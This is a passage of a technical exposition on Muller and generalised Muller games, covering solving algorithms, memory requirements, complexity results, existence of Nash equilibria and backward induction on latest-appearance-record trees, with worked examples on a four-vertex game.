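4. If Adam wins from some vertices of the trap, he also wins from them in the larger arena, because Eve cannot get out. Compute Adam's attractor to these vertices, record that he wins from all of it, delete it, and return to step 1 with the smaller arena and the same X.
5. If Adam wins nowhere in the trap, go on to the next child. If he wins nowhere for any child, Eve wins from every vertex that is left.

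In step 5, Eve wins by working through the children of X in rotation. While she is on child Y and the token is in her attractor, she forces it to a vertex outside Y and then moves on to the next child. While the token is in the trap, she follows her winning strategy there. If she eventually stays on one child forever, the token stays in that trap from some point on, and she wins by that strategy. If she keeps changing children, the token leaves every child infinitely often, so no child contains the recurring set. Eve wins in this case too, because every subset of X that wins for Adam lies inside some child.

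Player 1's values in the four-vertex game are a short example. For k = 2, one can count player 1 as winning whenever vertex 4 recurs, because {4} is the only possible recurring set that contains it. The tree then has the root {1, 2, 3, 4} with one child, {1, 2, 3}. Player 1 takes Eve's role, and her attractor to vertex 4 is just {4}, since player 2 can avoid moving there from vertex 2. Player 2 wins everywhere in the trap {1, 2, 3}, so the algorithm deletes these three vertices, starts again with vertex 4 alone, and finds that player 1 wins there.

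For k = 1, player 1 wins whenever 3 or 4 recurs, and the root's only child is {1, 2}. Her attractor to {3, 4} contains vertex 1, from which she can move to 3, and vertex 2, whose edges lead to 1 and 4. The attractor therefore contains every vertex and leaves no trap, so player 1 wins from every vertex. Both results agree with the table of values.

For a parity objective, every set in the tree has at most one child, so step 2 never has to choose between children. In general, the algorithm can take a very long time but uses little space, because it stores only one branch of the tree at a time. According to Hunter and Dawar, McNaughton's earlier algorithm takes time at most proportional to |V|² · |E| · |V|! and space at most proportional to |V|².

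### The memory that winning strategies need

Eve's rotation also shows how much memory she needs. If she wins the set X, she has to know which child she is attending to, and she needs separate memory states for each. If Adam wins X, her winning region splits into parts that each belong to one child. The current vertex shows which part the token is in, so the strategies for the parts can share their states. Dziembowski, Jurdziński and Walukiewicz turned this into an exact count, which one computes from the bottom of the tree upwards:

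- A set without children counts 1.
- A set that wins for Eve counts the sum of its children's numbers.
- A set that wins for Adam counts the largest of its children's numbers.

Whenever Eve can win, she can do it with as many memory states as the number at the root. For every Muller objective, there is an arena where she needs that many.

Horn illustrates this with four colours and the winning sets {a, b}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, c, d}. The root {a, b, c, d} has three children, {b, c, d}, {a, c, d} and {a, b, d}. No subset of {b, c, d} or {a, c, d} wins for Eve, so these two children count 1 each. The set {a, b, d} has the winning child {a, b}, whose children {a} and {b} count 1 each. So {a, b} and {a, b, d} both count 2, and the root counts 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. For Adam, sum and maximum swap roles and the result is 1, so he never needs memory.

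On a particular arena, a player may need fewer memory states than the number at the root. For the goal of visiting all three vertices infinitely often, the root has three children, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and its number is 3. On the three-vertex path, however, two memory states are enough. There, {1, 3} cannot be the set of vertices visited infinitely often, so one can count it as winning, which leaves the root with two children and the number 2.

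Eve can sometimes use less memory if she moves at random and only has to win with probability one. Horn showed that all childless children of a set that wins for Eve can then share one memory state, in which she moves at random, and that counting states this way gives the exact number that randomised strategies need. In the example with four colours, the number falls from 4 to 2. He also showed that for every Muller objective, at least one of the two players needs as much memory with random moves as without them.

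The next table applies both rules to the four goals on ten vertices whose encodings were compared earlier.

| The player wins if the recurring set | Memory states | With coin tosses | Opponent's memory states |
|---|---|---|---|
| is any non-empty set | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| has at least two vertices | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| contains both vertices of one of five fixed pairs | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| has an even number of vertices | 3,840 | 1,920 | 945 |

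All these numbers are far below the 36,288,000 records of the LAR, but some objectives need factorial memory. Horn cites Majumdar's result that for every number m of colours, there is a game that Eve can win only with at least (m/2)! memory states, even if she tosses coins.

If the family of sets that win for Eve is closed under union, every set that wins for Adam has at most one child, and Adam has a memoryless winning strategy wherever he can win. Streett objectives are closed under union, so a Rabin player, whose opponent has a Streett objective, never needs memory. For parity objectives, both players' families are closed under union, so neither player needs memory. All these bounds depend on the arena being finite. Grädel gives an example in which a player can move from vertex 0 to any positive number and wins if only 0 recurs. She can win by choosing a larger number each time, which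 a strategy with finite memory cannot do.

### How hard it is to find the winner

The complexity depends on how the winning sets are encoded, as the previous section described. The table adds the standard goals and one more encoding.

| The input gives the winning sets as | Deciding who wins |
|---|---|
| an explicit list of vertex sets | polynomial time |
| a Büchi or co-Büchi target | polynomial time |
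| parity priorities | polynomial time since November 2026 |
| Rabin pairs | NP-complete |
| Streett pairs | coNP-complete |
| a list of minimal winning sets, all of whose supersets also win | coNP-complete |
| a list of colour sets, a formula, a circuit or a Zielonka DAG | PSPACE-complete |

The PSPACE upper bound comes from McNaughton's algorithm, which runs in polynomial space. For the lower bound, Hunter and Dawar translate quantified Boolean formulas into Muller games, so an algorithm that solves the games would also decide whether the formulas are true.

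Rabin games are in NP because a Rabin player who can win has a memoryless winning strategy, which is short enough to guess. Once that strategy is fixed, only the Streett player has choices, and Grädel solves the resulting game in polynomial time. The algorithm splits the graph into its strongly connected components. If a component contains vertices of some Q but none of the matching R, the Streett player would lose by staying there and visiting those vertices of Q infinitely often, so the algorithm deletes them and splits the rest again. If a component needs no deletions, the Streett player can win in it by visiting every vertex infinitely often.

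To show that Rabin games are also NP-hard, Grädel turns a Boolean formula, given as a list of clauses, into a game. From a clause, the Rabin player moves to one of its literals, which is a variable or its negation. From a literal, the Streett player moves to any clause. The Rabin player wins if some literal recurs and its negation does not. If some assignment satisfies the formula, she can win by always choosing a literal that the assignment makes true. If no assignment does, each of her memoryless strategies must choose some x in one clause C and "not x" in another clause D, since otherwise her choices would give a satisfying assignment. The Streett player defeats such a strategy by alternating between C and D, so that only x and "not x" recur. Since a Rabin player never needs memory, she then has no winning strategy.

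The encoding also affects how hard it is to compute guaranteed values. If a player's utility is the highest recurring priority, she reaches threshold k exactly when some vertex of priority k or more recurs. Each threshold game is then a Büchi game, and the values take polynomial time to compute. Both players of the four-vertex game have utilities of this kind. If a ranking instead gives a large circuit for each threshold, the resulting games are PSPACE-hard.

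### Parity games in polynomial time

For decades, nobody knew the complexity of parity games. They lie in both NP and coNP, since whichever player wins can prove it by presenting a memoryless winning strategy, and such problems often turn out to have polynomial-time algorithms. In 2017, *Deciding Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time*, by Calude and colleagues, gave an algorithm that takes time roughly n to the power log d for n vertices and d priorities. The main idea is to keep a statistic about the play so far, using only polylogarithmic space. If the winner uses a memoryless winning strategy, she can be correctly identified from this statistic after a finite time.

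Progress on related games was slower. As recently as July 2026, *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) improved the subexponential time bound of a randomised algorithm for zero-sum turn-based games with and without chance. By early October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) included quasi-polynomial algorithms that an internal OpenAI model had produced for mean-payoff and stochastic games as well as parity games. In November, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reported a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an optimal strategy in any zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information.

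This algorithm also solves parity games, even though they involve no chance. Dell'Erba, Dumas and Schewe (2024), in *An Objective Improvement Approach to Solving Discounted Payoff Games*, describe a chain of known reductions that leads from parity games through mean-payoff and discounted games to simple stochastic games. Each link takes polynomial time:

- **From parity to mean payoff.** In an arena with n vertices, replace each priority c by the weight (−n)ᶜ. On a cycle that visits no vertex twice, the highest priority outweighs all lower ones together, so the average weight is positive if that priority is even and negative if it is odd. Memoryless strategies are enough in both games, and they always lead to such a cycle.
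- **From mean payoff to discounted payoff.** Multiply the weight at step t by λᵗ, for a number λ slightly below 1, and add up the results. After multiplication by 1 − λ, this sum approaches the average as λ approaches 1. A negative average on a cycle is at most −1/n, because the weights are integers and the cycle has at most n edges. If λ is close enough to 1, the discounted payoff therefore shows whether the average is negative.
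- **From discounted payoff to chance.** Rescale the weights to lie between 0 and 1. After each move, let the game continue with probability λ. If it stops, the maximising player wins with a probability equal to the current weight. Her total probability of winning is then the discounted payoff times 1 − λ.

For player 1's threshold of 2 in the four-vertex game, vertex 4 has priority 2 and the other vertices have priority 1. The corresponding weights are 16 and −4, which are rescaled to 1 and 0. In the resulting game of chance, player 1 wins if the token is at vertex 4 when the game stops. From vertex 4, she wins with certainty. From vertices 1 and 2, her probability of winning is 0 because player 2 keeps the token away from vertex 4.

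Parity games are also connected to linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear function under linear inequalities. In *From Parity and Payoff Games to Linear Programming*, Schewe assigns an unknown number x to each vertex of a mean-payoff game. At a vertex of the minimising player, x is at most the weight of each outgoing edge plus the number at its end. At a vertex of the maximising player, x only has to be at most the largest of these sums. This second condition is not a linear inequality, so Schewe replaces the maximum of t₁, …, tᵣ by the logarithm, to a large base b, of bᵗ¹ + … + bᵗʳ. If b is greater than rⁿ, the error at each step is less than 1/n, which is too small to make the total weight of a negative cycle non-negative. Substituting y = bˣ then makes every inequality linear.

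However, the coefficients are powers of b, and they can have exponentially many digits if the game began as a parity game. Until recently, every known polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming needed more arithmetic steps for longer numbers. In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, whose number of steps does not depend on the number of digits. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimization. The algorithm solves Schewe's linear programs in polynomially many arithmetic steps, but a single step may still involve a number with exponentially many digits. The reduction alone therefore does not show that parity games can be solved in polynomial time in the usual sense, but the algorithm for stochastic games does.

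Researchers have also used games to show that several versions of the simplex method for linear programming, including two that choose their steps at random, do not run in polynomial time, as *Strategy Improvement, the Simplex Algorithm and Lopsidedness* (2025) recounts.

### What the new results leave open for Muller games

A polynomial-time algorithm for parity games would not make Muller games easy, because the parity game built from the LAR can be factorially large. Muller games with colours are PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for them would imply that P = PSPACE, and therefore that P = NP.

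A finer lower bound depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for clauses of three literals, takes time exponential in the number of variables. It implied that no algorithm could solve Muller games with n vertices and m colours in time 2 to the power o(m log m) times a polynomial in n. Since m! grows at about the rate of 2 to the power m log m, the LAR seemed close to optimal. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. The refutation does not produce a faster algorithm for Muller games, because the proof of the lower bound translates formulas into games, not games into formulas. Whether the factor m! can be avoided is now an open question.

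A weaker bound excludes running times of the form (2ᵐ · n)ᶜ, for any constant c, unless there is a fast algorithm for finding k vertices of a graph that are all linked to each other. "Fast" means that the running time is a factor that depends only on k, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the graph whose exponent does not grow with k. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that no such algorithm exists, but refuting the hypothesis would not necessarily yield one.

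## Why an equilibrium always exists when players take turns

Every generalised Muller game has a pure Nash equilibrium from every starting vertex. In the proof, each player first follows a strategy that secures her guaranteed value, and these strategies together produce a play. If one player deviates from that play, all the others cooperate to hold her to her guaranteed value, which is never more than the play already gave her, so she gains nothing by deviating. Le Roux (2013), in *Infinite sequential Nash equilibrium*, used an argument of this kind for a much wider class of games, and the argument becomes quite short for recurring sets.

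### Securing the guaranteed value throughout a play

A strategy that guarantees player i the value of the starting vertex may not be good enough later. The others may make a move that helps her, so that the token reaches a vertex with a higher value, and the old strategy could waste the opportunity. She therefore plays as follows:

1. At the starting vertex v, she adopts a strategy that guarantees her valᵢ(v).
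2. She follows it for as long as the values of the vertices she sees stay the same.
3. When the token arrives at a vertex w with a higher value, she switches to a strategy that guarantees valᵢ(w) from w, and goes back to step 2.

The value never falls while she plays this way. Suppose her current strategy guarantees k and the token arrives at w. She will then get at least k whatever the others do. Her payoff is prefix-independent, so she would get the same if the play had started at w. The rest of her strategy therefore guarantees k from w, so valᵢ(w) is at least k.

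Her utility function has finitely many values, so she switches only finitely often. After the last switch she follows a single strategy forever, and it gives her at least the value of the vertex where she adopted it. No vertex on the play has a higher value, so her utility is at least valᵢ(v) for every vertex v that the token visits.

It matters that she switches only when the value has risen. Le Roux gives an example with one player, who repeatedly chooses 0 or 1 and loses only if she chooses 0 forever. The plan "0 now, and 1 from then on" wins. But if she restarts this plan at every step, she chooses 0 forever and loses. Player 1 of the four-vertex game could make the same mistake. The plan "in now, and out at the next visit" guarantees her utility 1, but if she restarts it at every visit, she never leaves and may get 0.

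### The punishment argument

Let ρ be the play that results when every player uses a strategy that secures her values in this way. These strategies alone need not form an equilibrium. In the four-vertex game, for example, each player can secure her values by always going out, but player 1 would then gain by going in.

Threats remove such temptations. In the equilibrium, player j does the following:

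1. While the history is a beginning of ρ, she makes the next move of ρ.
2. If the token has left ρ, she checks who moved it off. Every vertex has one owner, so there is exactly one culprit, player i.
3. If she is not the culprit, she plays her part of a coalition strategy that holds player i to valᵢ(w), where w is the vertex to which player i moved. She continues with this forever, even if the token returns to vertices of ρ.
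4. If she is the culprit herself, she may move anywhere.

The coalition needs no communication during the game, because its members fix the joint strategy in advance and all see the same history.

If everyone follows these strategies, the outcome is ρ. Suppose now that player i changes her strategy and the play changes as a result. It first departs from ρ at some vertex v of hers, where she moves to w instead of following ρ. Because v is hers, valᵢ(v) is the highest value among the successors of v, and so valᵢ(w) ≤ valᵢ(v). Altogether,

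her new utility ≤ valᵢ(w) ≤ valᵢ(v) ≤ uᵢ(Inf(ρ)).

The first inequality holds because the other players punish her for deviating, and the last holds because ρ gives her at least the value of every vertex on it. She gains nothing by deviating, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

### Which plays are equilibrium outcomes

The punishment argument uses only one property of ρ, namely that no player passes a vertex of hers from which she could guarantee more than ρ gives her. This property characterises the outcomes of equilibria: a play ρ is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium exactly when

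uᵢ(Inf(ρ)) ≥ valᵢ(v) for every player i and every vertex v of hers on ρ.

If the condition holds, the threats above make ρ an equilibrium outcome. For the converse, suppose that ρ is the outcome of some profile and that the condition fails for player i at her vertex v. She can follow ρ until the token reaches v and then switch to a strategy that guarantees her valᵢ(v), however the others punish her. Because the payoff is prefix-independent, the moves before v do not reduce her payoff. She gains by deviating, so the profile is not an equilibrium.

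Vertices that belong to other players add no further conditions. If player i does not own v, then valᵢ(v) is the lowest value among the successors of v, so it is at most the value of the next vertex on ρ. The same comparison holds at each later vertex until ρ reaches one that player i owns, where the condition applies. If ρ never reaches one, the coalition could produce the rest of ρ on its own, so valᵢ(v) is at most uᵢ(Inf(ρ)). Every equilibrium therefore gives each player at least her value at the starting vertex.

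In a game where each player either wins or loses, the condition is that a player who loses ρ has no winning strategy from any of her vertices on ρ.

### The equilibria of the four-vertex game

Player 1 can guarantee 1 at vertex 1, and player 2 can guarantee 1 at vertex 2. At a sink the value equals the utility of staying there, so sinks never violate the condition. This leaves four cases to check:

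| Play | Player 1 gets (needs) | Player 2 gets (needs) | Equilibrium outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 leaves at once | 1 (1) | 0 (nothing, since the token never reaches vertex 2) | yes |
| Player 1 leaves at a later visit | 1 (1) | 0 (1) | no |
| Player 2 leaves at some visit | 2 (1) | 1 (1) | yes |
| Nobody leaves | 0 (1) | 2 (1) | no |

The equilibrium payoffs are therefore (1, 0) and (2, 1). In an equilibrium, the players cannot alternate between vertices 1 and 2 forever, because player 1 would rather leave. Player 1 can leave at once but not later, because once the token reaches vertex 2, player 2 can secure a payoff of 1 by moving to vertex 4 and has no reason to send the token back to a player who is about to leave.

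To get the payoffs (2, 1), player 1 can go in on her first visit and out on every later one, while player 2 always goes out. If player 2 goes in, player 1 punishes her by leaving, and player 2 gets 0 instead of 1. Player 1 needs memory for this because she has to treat her first visit differently from the others.

The existence proof produces one of these equilibria, and which one depends on how player 1 secures her value. If she leaves at once, the result is (1, 0). If she plans to go in now and leave at the next visit, player 2 moves to vertex 4, and the result is (2, 1).

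The proof can thus produce an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another one. *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* gives an example on a graph of the same shape. Both players like alternating forever best, and each would rather leave than have the other leave. Player 1 cannot guarantee that player 2 will stay, so she secures her second-best outcome by leaving immediately, and this is the equilibrium the proof constructs. Alternating forever is also an equilibrium outcome, because it gives both players their favourite outcome.

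### What the proof needs

The punishments depend on determinacy. By the definition of valᵢ(w), player i cannot force more than valᵢ(w), but in an undetermined game the coalition might not be able to stop player i from getting more either. The theorem of Büchi and Landweber shows that games with Muller objectives are determined, so the coalition can always do this.

The players must also be able to react to a deviation. Le Roux (2018), in *From winning strategy to Nash equilibrium*, constructs a game in which three players simultaneously choose one of six options each. Each of the three possible outcomes makes a different player the only winner. Any two players can together force any outcome, but the game still has no pure equilibrium, because after every combination of choices some loser could have won by choosing differently. The other two could have stopped her, but they had already made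 their choices. When players take turns, the others can see a deviation and respond to it.

Because the number of utilities is finite, there is a highest utility that a player can guarantee, and she switches strategies only finitely often. Le Roux and Pauly (2014), in *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games*, show that an equilibrium may not exist when there are infinitely many utilities. In their example, a single player can stay or leave at each step. If she leaves after n stays, she gets n/(n + 1), and if she never leaves, she gets 0. Whatever she does, she could have done better, so no strategy is an equilibrium.

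Le Roux's 2013 theorem guarantees an equilibrium even with countably many outcomes and infinitely many players, as long as two conditions hold. The plays with any given outcome must form a Borel set, and no player may have an infinite sequence of outcomes in which she prefers each to the one before. For instance, the theorem covers players who want to reach a target in as few steps as possible, since a player who now needs 20 steps can improve at most 20 times.

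Prefix independence is mainly a convenience that allows each vertex to have a single value, however the token got there. Le Roux does without it by giving each history its own value, and the rest of the argument is much the same. He obtains the coalition's strategies directly from Martin's theorem, so his result is a transfer theorem that derives the existence of equilibria in games with many players and many outcomes from the determinacy of two-player win/lose games. *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games* credits Thuijsman and Raghavan, and Grädel and Ummels, with earlier results of this type.

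That paper also contains a transfer theorem for finite graphs, which yields equilibria in finite-memory strategies. For each player, a finite set of finite-memory strategies must be enough to win all the threshold games that can arise after any history, and a finite automaton must detect when each of these strategies is optimal. A further condition, called Mont, requires that if each additional detour before a fixed ending improves the play for a player, then making detours forever is also better for her than making none. The player who can stay or leave violates this condition, since each further stay improves her payoff but staying forever gives her 0.

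Preferences over recurring sets always satisfy the Mont condition. Le Roux and Pauly (2016) point out in *From finite-memory winning strategies to finite-memory Nash equilibria* that a finite detour makes no difference to a player with prefix-independent preferences, so it cannot be an improvement. The conditions apply to each player separately, so players in the same game can have different kinds of goals.

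### Preferences that are not total

A player may be unable to compare some outcomes, as under the inclusion order on recurring targets. We write x ≺ᵢ y if player i prefers y to x. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no player can reach an outcome she prefers to the current one by changing only her own strategy. Being able to reach an incomparable outcome does not rule out an equilibrium.

An equilibrium still exists if there are finitely many outcomes and each player's relation is acyclic, which means that no chain of preferences x ≺ᵢ y ≺ᵢ … leads back to x. The relation does not even have to be transitive. One can turn it into a utility function by numbering the outcomes:

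1. Choose an outcome that player i does not prefer to any remaining outcome. If there were none, one could move from each outcome to a worse one forever, and since there are finitely many, this would produce a cycle.
2. Give it the lowest unused number, remove it, and repeat.

If x ≺ᵢ y, this procedure removes x before y, so y gets the higher number. The game with these numbers as utilities is a generalised Muller game, so it has an equilibrium. Any deviation that player i preferred under her original relation would also raise her number, but no player can raise her number by deviating alone from this equilibrium. It is therefore an equilibrium for the original preferences too. Le Roux begins his proof for many players with the same step.

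For the inclusion order, one can use either the counting order or the lexicographic order, since adding a target increases the utility in both. Using the highest index of a recurring target would not work, because {b} and {a, b} would have the same utility. An equilibrium for that utility might therefore leave a player with {b} when she could have had {a, b}.

Different numberings can lead to different equilibria. Suppose player 1 of the four-vertex game likes {4} best but cannot compare {3} with {1, 2}. Alternating forever is then an equilibrium outcome, because player 1 cannot force the token to vertex 4 and has no reason to leave. A numbering that places {1, 2} above {3} leads to this equilibrium, but one that places {3} above {1, 2} does not.

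The same idea yields approximate equilibria. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and players ignore improvements of 0.1 or less. Each player's preference is then acyclic, but her indifference is not transitive, since she is indifferent between 0.50 and 0.58 and between 0.58 and 0.66, but prefers 0.66 to 0.50. Rounding every payoff down to a multiple of 0.1 leaves at most eleven levels, and every improvement of more than 0.1 reaches a higher level. An equilibrium for the rounded payoffs is therefore a profile in which nobody can gain more than 0.1. In the earlier example, the player who can stay or leave can leave after nine stays with a payoff of 0.9. Le Roux and Pauly note that such equilibria exist for any margin above zero whenever the payoffs are bounded and Borel, and describe the result as folklore.

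When there are infinitely many outcomes, ranking all of them strictly can be a mistake. Le Roux considers a player who prefers outcome 1 to 0, 3 to 2, 5 to 4 and so on, with no other preferences, and an opponent with the opposite preferences. The two players have an equilibrium in every game where, for each set of outcomes, either player 1 can force the result into the set or player 2 can keep it out. But for any extension of both preferences to strict total orders, some game of this kind has no equilibrium. Here it is better to allow ties and give player 1 utility 1 for every odd number and 0 for every even one.

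### Cyclic preferences

If a player's preferences are not acyclic, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose a single player starts at a vertex with edges to three sinks a, b and c, and prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Whichever sink she chooses, she would rather have chosen another, so there is no equilibrium.

A group that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose three designers share responsibility for a program and rank the outcomes a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b from best to worst. Then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

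Some games have an equilibrium despite cyclic preferences, for instance if only one recurring set is possible. For finite games in which players take turns, Le Roux had already shown that acyclic preferences are exactly those that guarantee an equilibrium in every game. His theorem for infinite games extends this result, because a player with cyclic preferences can go round the cycle forever, each time moving to an outcome she prefers to the last.

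### A shortcut for two players

With two players, an equilibrium can do without any watching for deviations. Le Roux's two-player transfer theorem combines a winning strategy from one win/lose game with a winning strategy from another. If player 1 ranks the outcomes strictly, the construction is as follows:

1. Start with the set M of all outcomes.
2. Go through the outcomes from player 1's worst to her best. Remove an outcome from M if player 1 has a strategy that forces the result to be one of the others still in M.
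3. Let m be player 2's favourite among the outcomes left in M. Player 1 uses a strategy that forces the result into M.
4. Player 2 uses a strategy that rules out every outcome that player 1 ranks above m, as well as every member of M that player 1 ranks below m.

Player 2 has such a strategy because step 2 did not remove m. When the procedure came to m, the other outcomes still in M were exactly those that player 2 now has to rule out. Player 1 could not force one of them, so by determinacy player 2 can prevent them all. The two strategies together produce m. Neither player can do better, because m is player 2's favourite outcome in M and her strategy rules out everything player 1 ranks above m.

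With n outcomes, finding an equilibrium requires determining the winner of at most n win/lose games and computing two winning strategies. The preferences only need to be acyclic, because one can first extend them to strict orders.

In the four-vertex game, player 1's ranking from worst to best is {1, 2}, {3}, {4}. She can avoid {1, 2} by leaving, so the procedure removes it. She cannot force {4}, so {3} stays. She can force {3} by leaving at once, so the procedure removes {4}, and only {3} is left. Player 2 must then rule out {4}, which she does by always going in. The result is the memoryless equilibrium with payoffs (1, 0).

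### Threats that would hurt the players who make them

Because the coalition ignores its members' utilities, an equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would want to carry out. For example, suppose player 1 in the four-vertex game instead gets 0 in {3} and 1 in {1, 2}, with everything else unchanged. Leaving then gives her the worst outcome, and she can guarantee herself at least 1 by never leaving.

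The payoffs (2, 1) still come from an equilibrium, in which player 1 goes in once and threatens to leave if the token ever comes back, and player 2 moves to vertex 4. If player 2 sent the token back instead and player 1 carried out her threat, both would get 0, though player 1 could have had at least 1 by going in again. If player 2 does not believe the threat, she can send the token back every time and hope for her favourite outcome, alternating forever.

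Le Roux and Pauly call such threats empty and say they are a common reason for regarding Nash equilibrium as irrational in games where players take turns. The definition allows them because it only compares the outcome with what a player could get by deviating alone. In equilibrium nobody deviates, so the threats are never carried out and never hurt the players who make them. Empty threats also lower the guaranteed values, which makes it easier for a play to meet the condition for an equilibrium outcome. The usual remedy is subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to be an equilibrium after every history.

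How serious the objection is depends on what the strategies represent. If they are programs that their designers can no longer change, each program will carry out its punishment even if this hurts its designer, so the other designers have to take the punishment into account. If the designers can revise their programs after a deviation, they have good reason to drop a punishment that hurts them.

Punishing a deviator is fairly natural in a win/lose game, but when players have richer rankings, Paul and Simon consider it "a challenging task" even to find assumptions about rationality that would justify threats. They also question whether threats lead to efficient outcomes, so they prefer to construct an equilibrium by backward induction, the standard method for finite games.

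## Computing an equilibrium by backward induction

Backward induction solves a finite game from the end. At each last decision, the player to move picks the result she likes best. One step earlier, the player knows what will follow each of her moves, so she can also pick her best result, and this continues back to the start. According to *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007), Kuhn used this method in 1953 to show that finite turn-based games have equilibria. The method also works on any finite graph without cycles. *A four-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria in pure stationary strategies* (2014) calls the absence of cycles a crucial assumption, but an arena always has cycles because play never ends. Paul and Simon therefore unfold the arena into a finite tree and apply backward induction to the tree.

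### When to stop a play

The simplest tree would end each branch when the token returns to a vertex it has already visited, on the assumption that this loop then repeats forever. *First Cycle Games* (Aminof and Rubin, 2014) studies two-player games that stop this way and proves that, for parity and mean-payoff goals, the same player wins the short game and the infinite one.

This is false for recurring sets in general. On Grädel's path of three vertices, a player wins if she visits all three infinitely often. If she starts in the middle, the first loop goes to one end and back, so it contains only two vertices. Every branch of the tree therefore counts as a loss, although she can win by alternating between the two loops, which together contain all three vertices.

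Paul and Simon instead end a branch when a latest appearance record repeats. On the same path, the token can now visit both ends before any record repeats, so the tree contains a winning branch. If a loop of records repeats forever, the recurring set is the largest hit set on the loop. When two loops share a record, the largest hit set of the combined loop is the largest hit set of one of them, so combining loops no longer creates a new recurring set.

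### The LAR tree

The construction has five steps:

1. The root is a record that lists the other vertices in a fixed order, then the marker, then the starting vertex.
2. Each node has one child for every edge that leaves the token's current vertex. The child contains the updated record.
3. A branch ends at the first record that already occurs higher up on it. This node is a leaf.
4. The two appearances of the repeated record enclose a loop. Label the leaf with every player's utility for the largest hit set on that loop.
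5. Work from the leaves to the root. At each node, the owner of the current vertex picks the child whose label gives her the most, with ties going to the vertex that comes first in the fixed order. The node takes over the label of that child.

Steps 4 and 5 make up Paul and Simon's Procedure 2. The tree is finite because there are finitely many records, so every branch eventually repeats one.

In the four-vertex game, the root is 234#1. If both players keep choosing "in", the records are 234#1, #3412, 34#21 and 34#12, and then 34#21 repeats. The largest hit set in the loop between its two appearances is {1, 2}, so the leaf gets the label (0, 2). Going out leads to a sink, where the branch soon ends with the label (1, 0) at vertex 3 or (2, 1) at vertex 4. The tree has seventeen nodes, and the table lists the four that involve a choice, from the bottom up.

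| Record | Who moves | Out gives | In gives | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34#12 | player 2 | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | in |
| 34#21 | player 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | out |
| #3412 | player 2 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | out |
| 234#1 | player 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | in |

On her second visit to vertex 2, player 2 would go back in, because in the tree that counts as alternating forever. Player 1 would therefore leave one step earlier. Player 2 anticipates this and leaves on her first visit, so player 1 can safely go in at the start. The result is (2, 1), one of the game's two equilibrium payoffs.

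Stopping the tree at the first repeated vertex gives a different answer. Player 2 then has only one decision, and going in already closes the loop. She prefers the loop, so player 1 leaves at once. The result is (1, 0), which is also an equilibrium payoff but is worse for both players.

The update rule as printed has a mistake in its third case, which leaves the record unchanged when the token follows an edge from a vertex to itself. At vertex 4, the record 3#124 would then repeat immediately, and the leaf would get the utilities of {1, 2, 4}, a set that cannot recur. If all such impossible sets have utility 0, the procedure makes both players go in forever, which gives (0, 2), not an equilibrium payoff. The standard rule moves the marker to just before the 4, so the hit set is {4}. Paul and Simon's own discussion of this game agrees with the standard rule.

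### Using the tree for a single goal

To find what a group of players can force, Procedure 1 uses the same tree but replaces the utilities with "yes" and "no". A leaf gets "yes" if its set belongs to a given family. A node where a member of the group moves gets "yes" if at least one child has it, and any other node gets "yes" only if all its children have it.

If the group is player i alone and the family consists of the sets worth at least k to her, the root gets "yes" exactly when she can guarantee k. For player 1 of the four-vertex game and k = 1, the only leaf that gets "no" is the one for {1, 2}. The node 34#12 also gets "no", because player 2 can close the loop from there, but 34#21 gets "yes" because player 1 can leave. Both children of #3412 therefore have "yes", and so does the root. For k = 2, the root gets "no" because player 2 can always avoid vertex 4. Player 1's guaranteed value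 is therefore 1, as the threshold games showed.

### A gap in the published argument

Paul and Simon turn the choices in the tree into strategies for the infinite game by letting each player remember only the current record. Whenever a record comes up, the player makes the choice that the tree assigns to it. They say that breaking ties by a fixed order makes these strategies well defined.

However, one record can occur at several nodes, and the best choice may differ between them. Suppose the four-vertex game has an additional starting vertex 0, where player 1 moves the token to vertex 1 or 2, and suppose the fixed order is 0, 2, 1, 3, 4. Two histories lead to the same record:

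| History | Records | Choice of player 2 at 340#12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 1 2 1 2 | 2134#0, 2#3401, #34012, 340#21, 340#12 | in |
| 0 2 1 2 | 2134#0, #13402, #34021, 340#12 | out |

After the first history, if player 2 goes in, the play reaches 340#21, which is already on the branch. The branch ends there, and player 2 gets 2 for the endless alternation. After the second history, 340#21 is new, so player 1 would choose next. She would leave and player 2 would get 0, so player 2 goes out and gets 1.

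A strategy that depends only on the record must keep one of these choices, and if it keeps the wrong one, the profile may not be an equilibrium. Both moves from vertex 0 lead to the label (2, 1), so the tie-breaking order selects vertex 2. There, player 2 also has a tie and moves to vertex 1. Player 1 moves back to vertex 2, and the record is 340#12. If the stored choice is "in", player 2 returns the token to vertex 1 and player 1 leaves. The payoffs are then (1, 0), but player 2 could have received 1 by choosing "out". If the stored choice is "out", the payoffs are (2, 1) and the profile is an equilibrium. The printed procedure does not specify which choice to store.

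Paul and Simon rely on these strategies for their theorem that an equilibrium always exists. They state that a player has an incentive to deviate in the infinite game exactly when she has one in the tree, but omit the full proof for lack of space. Their publisher lists no correction, Simon's page links only to the published version, and Le Roux cites the result without mentioning a problem. The counterexample above and the repair below do not come from a published source, so their only support is the argument given here. The theorem is still true, because the punishment argument proves it independently.

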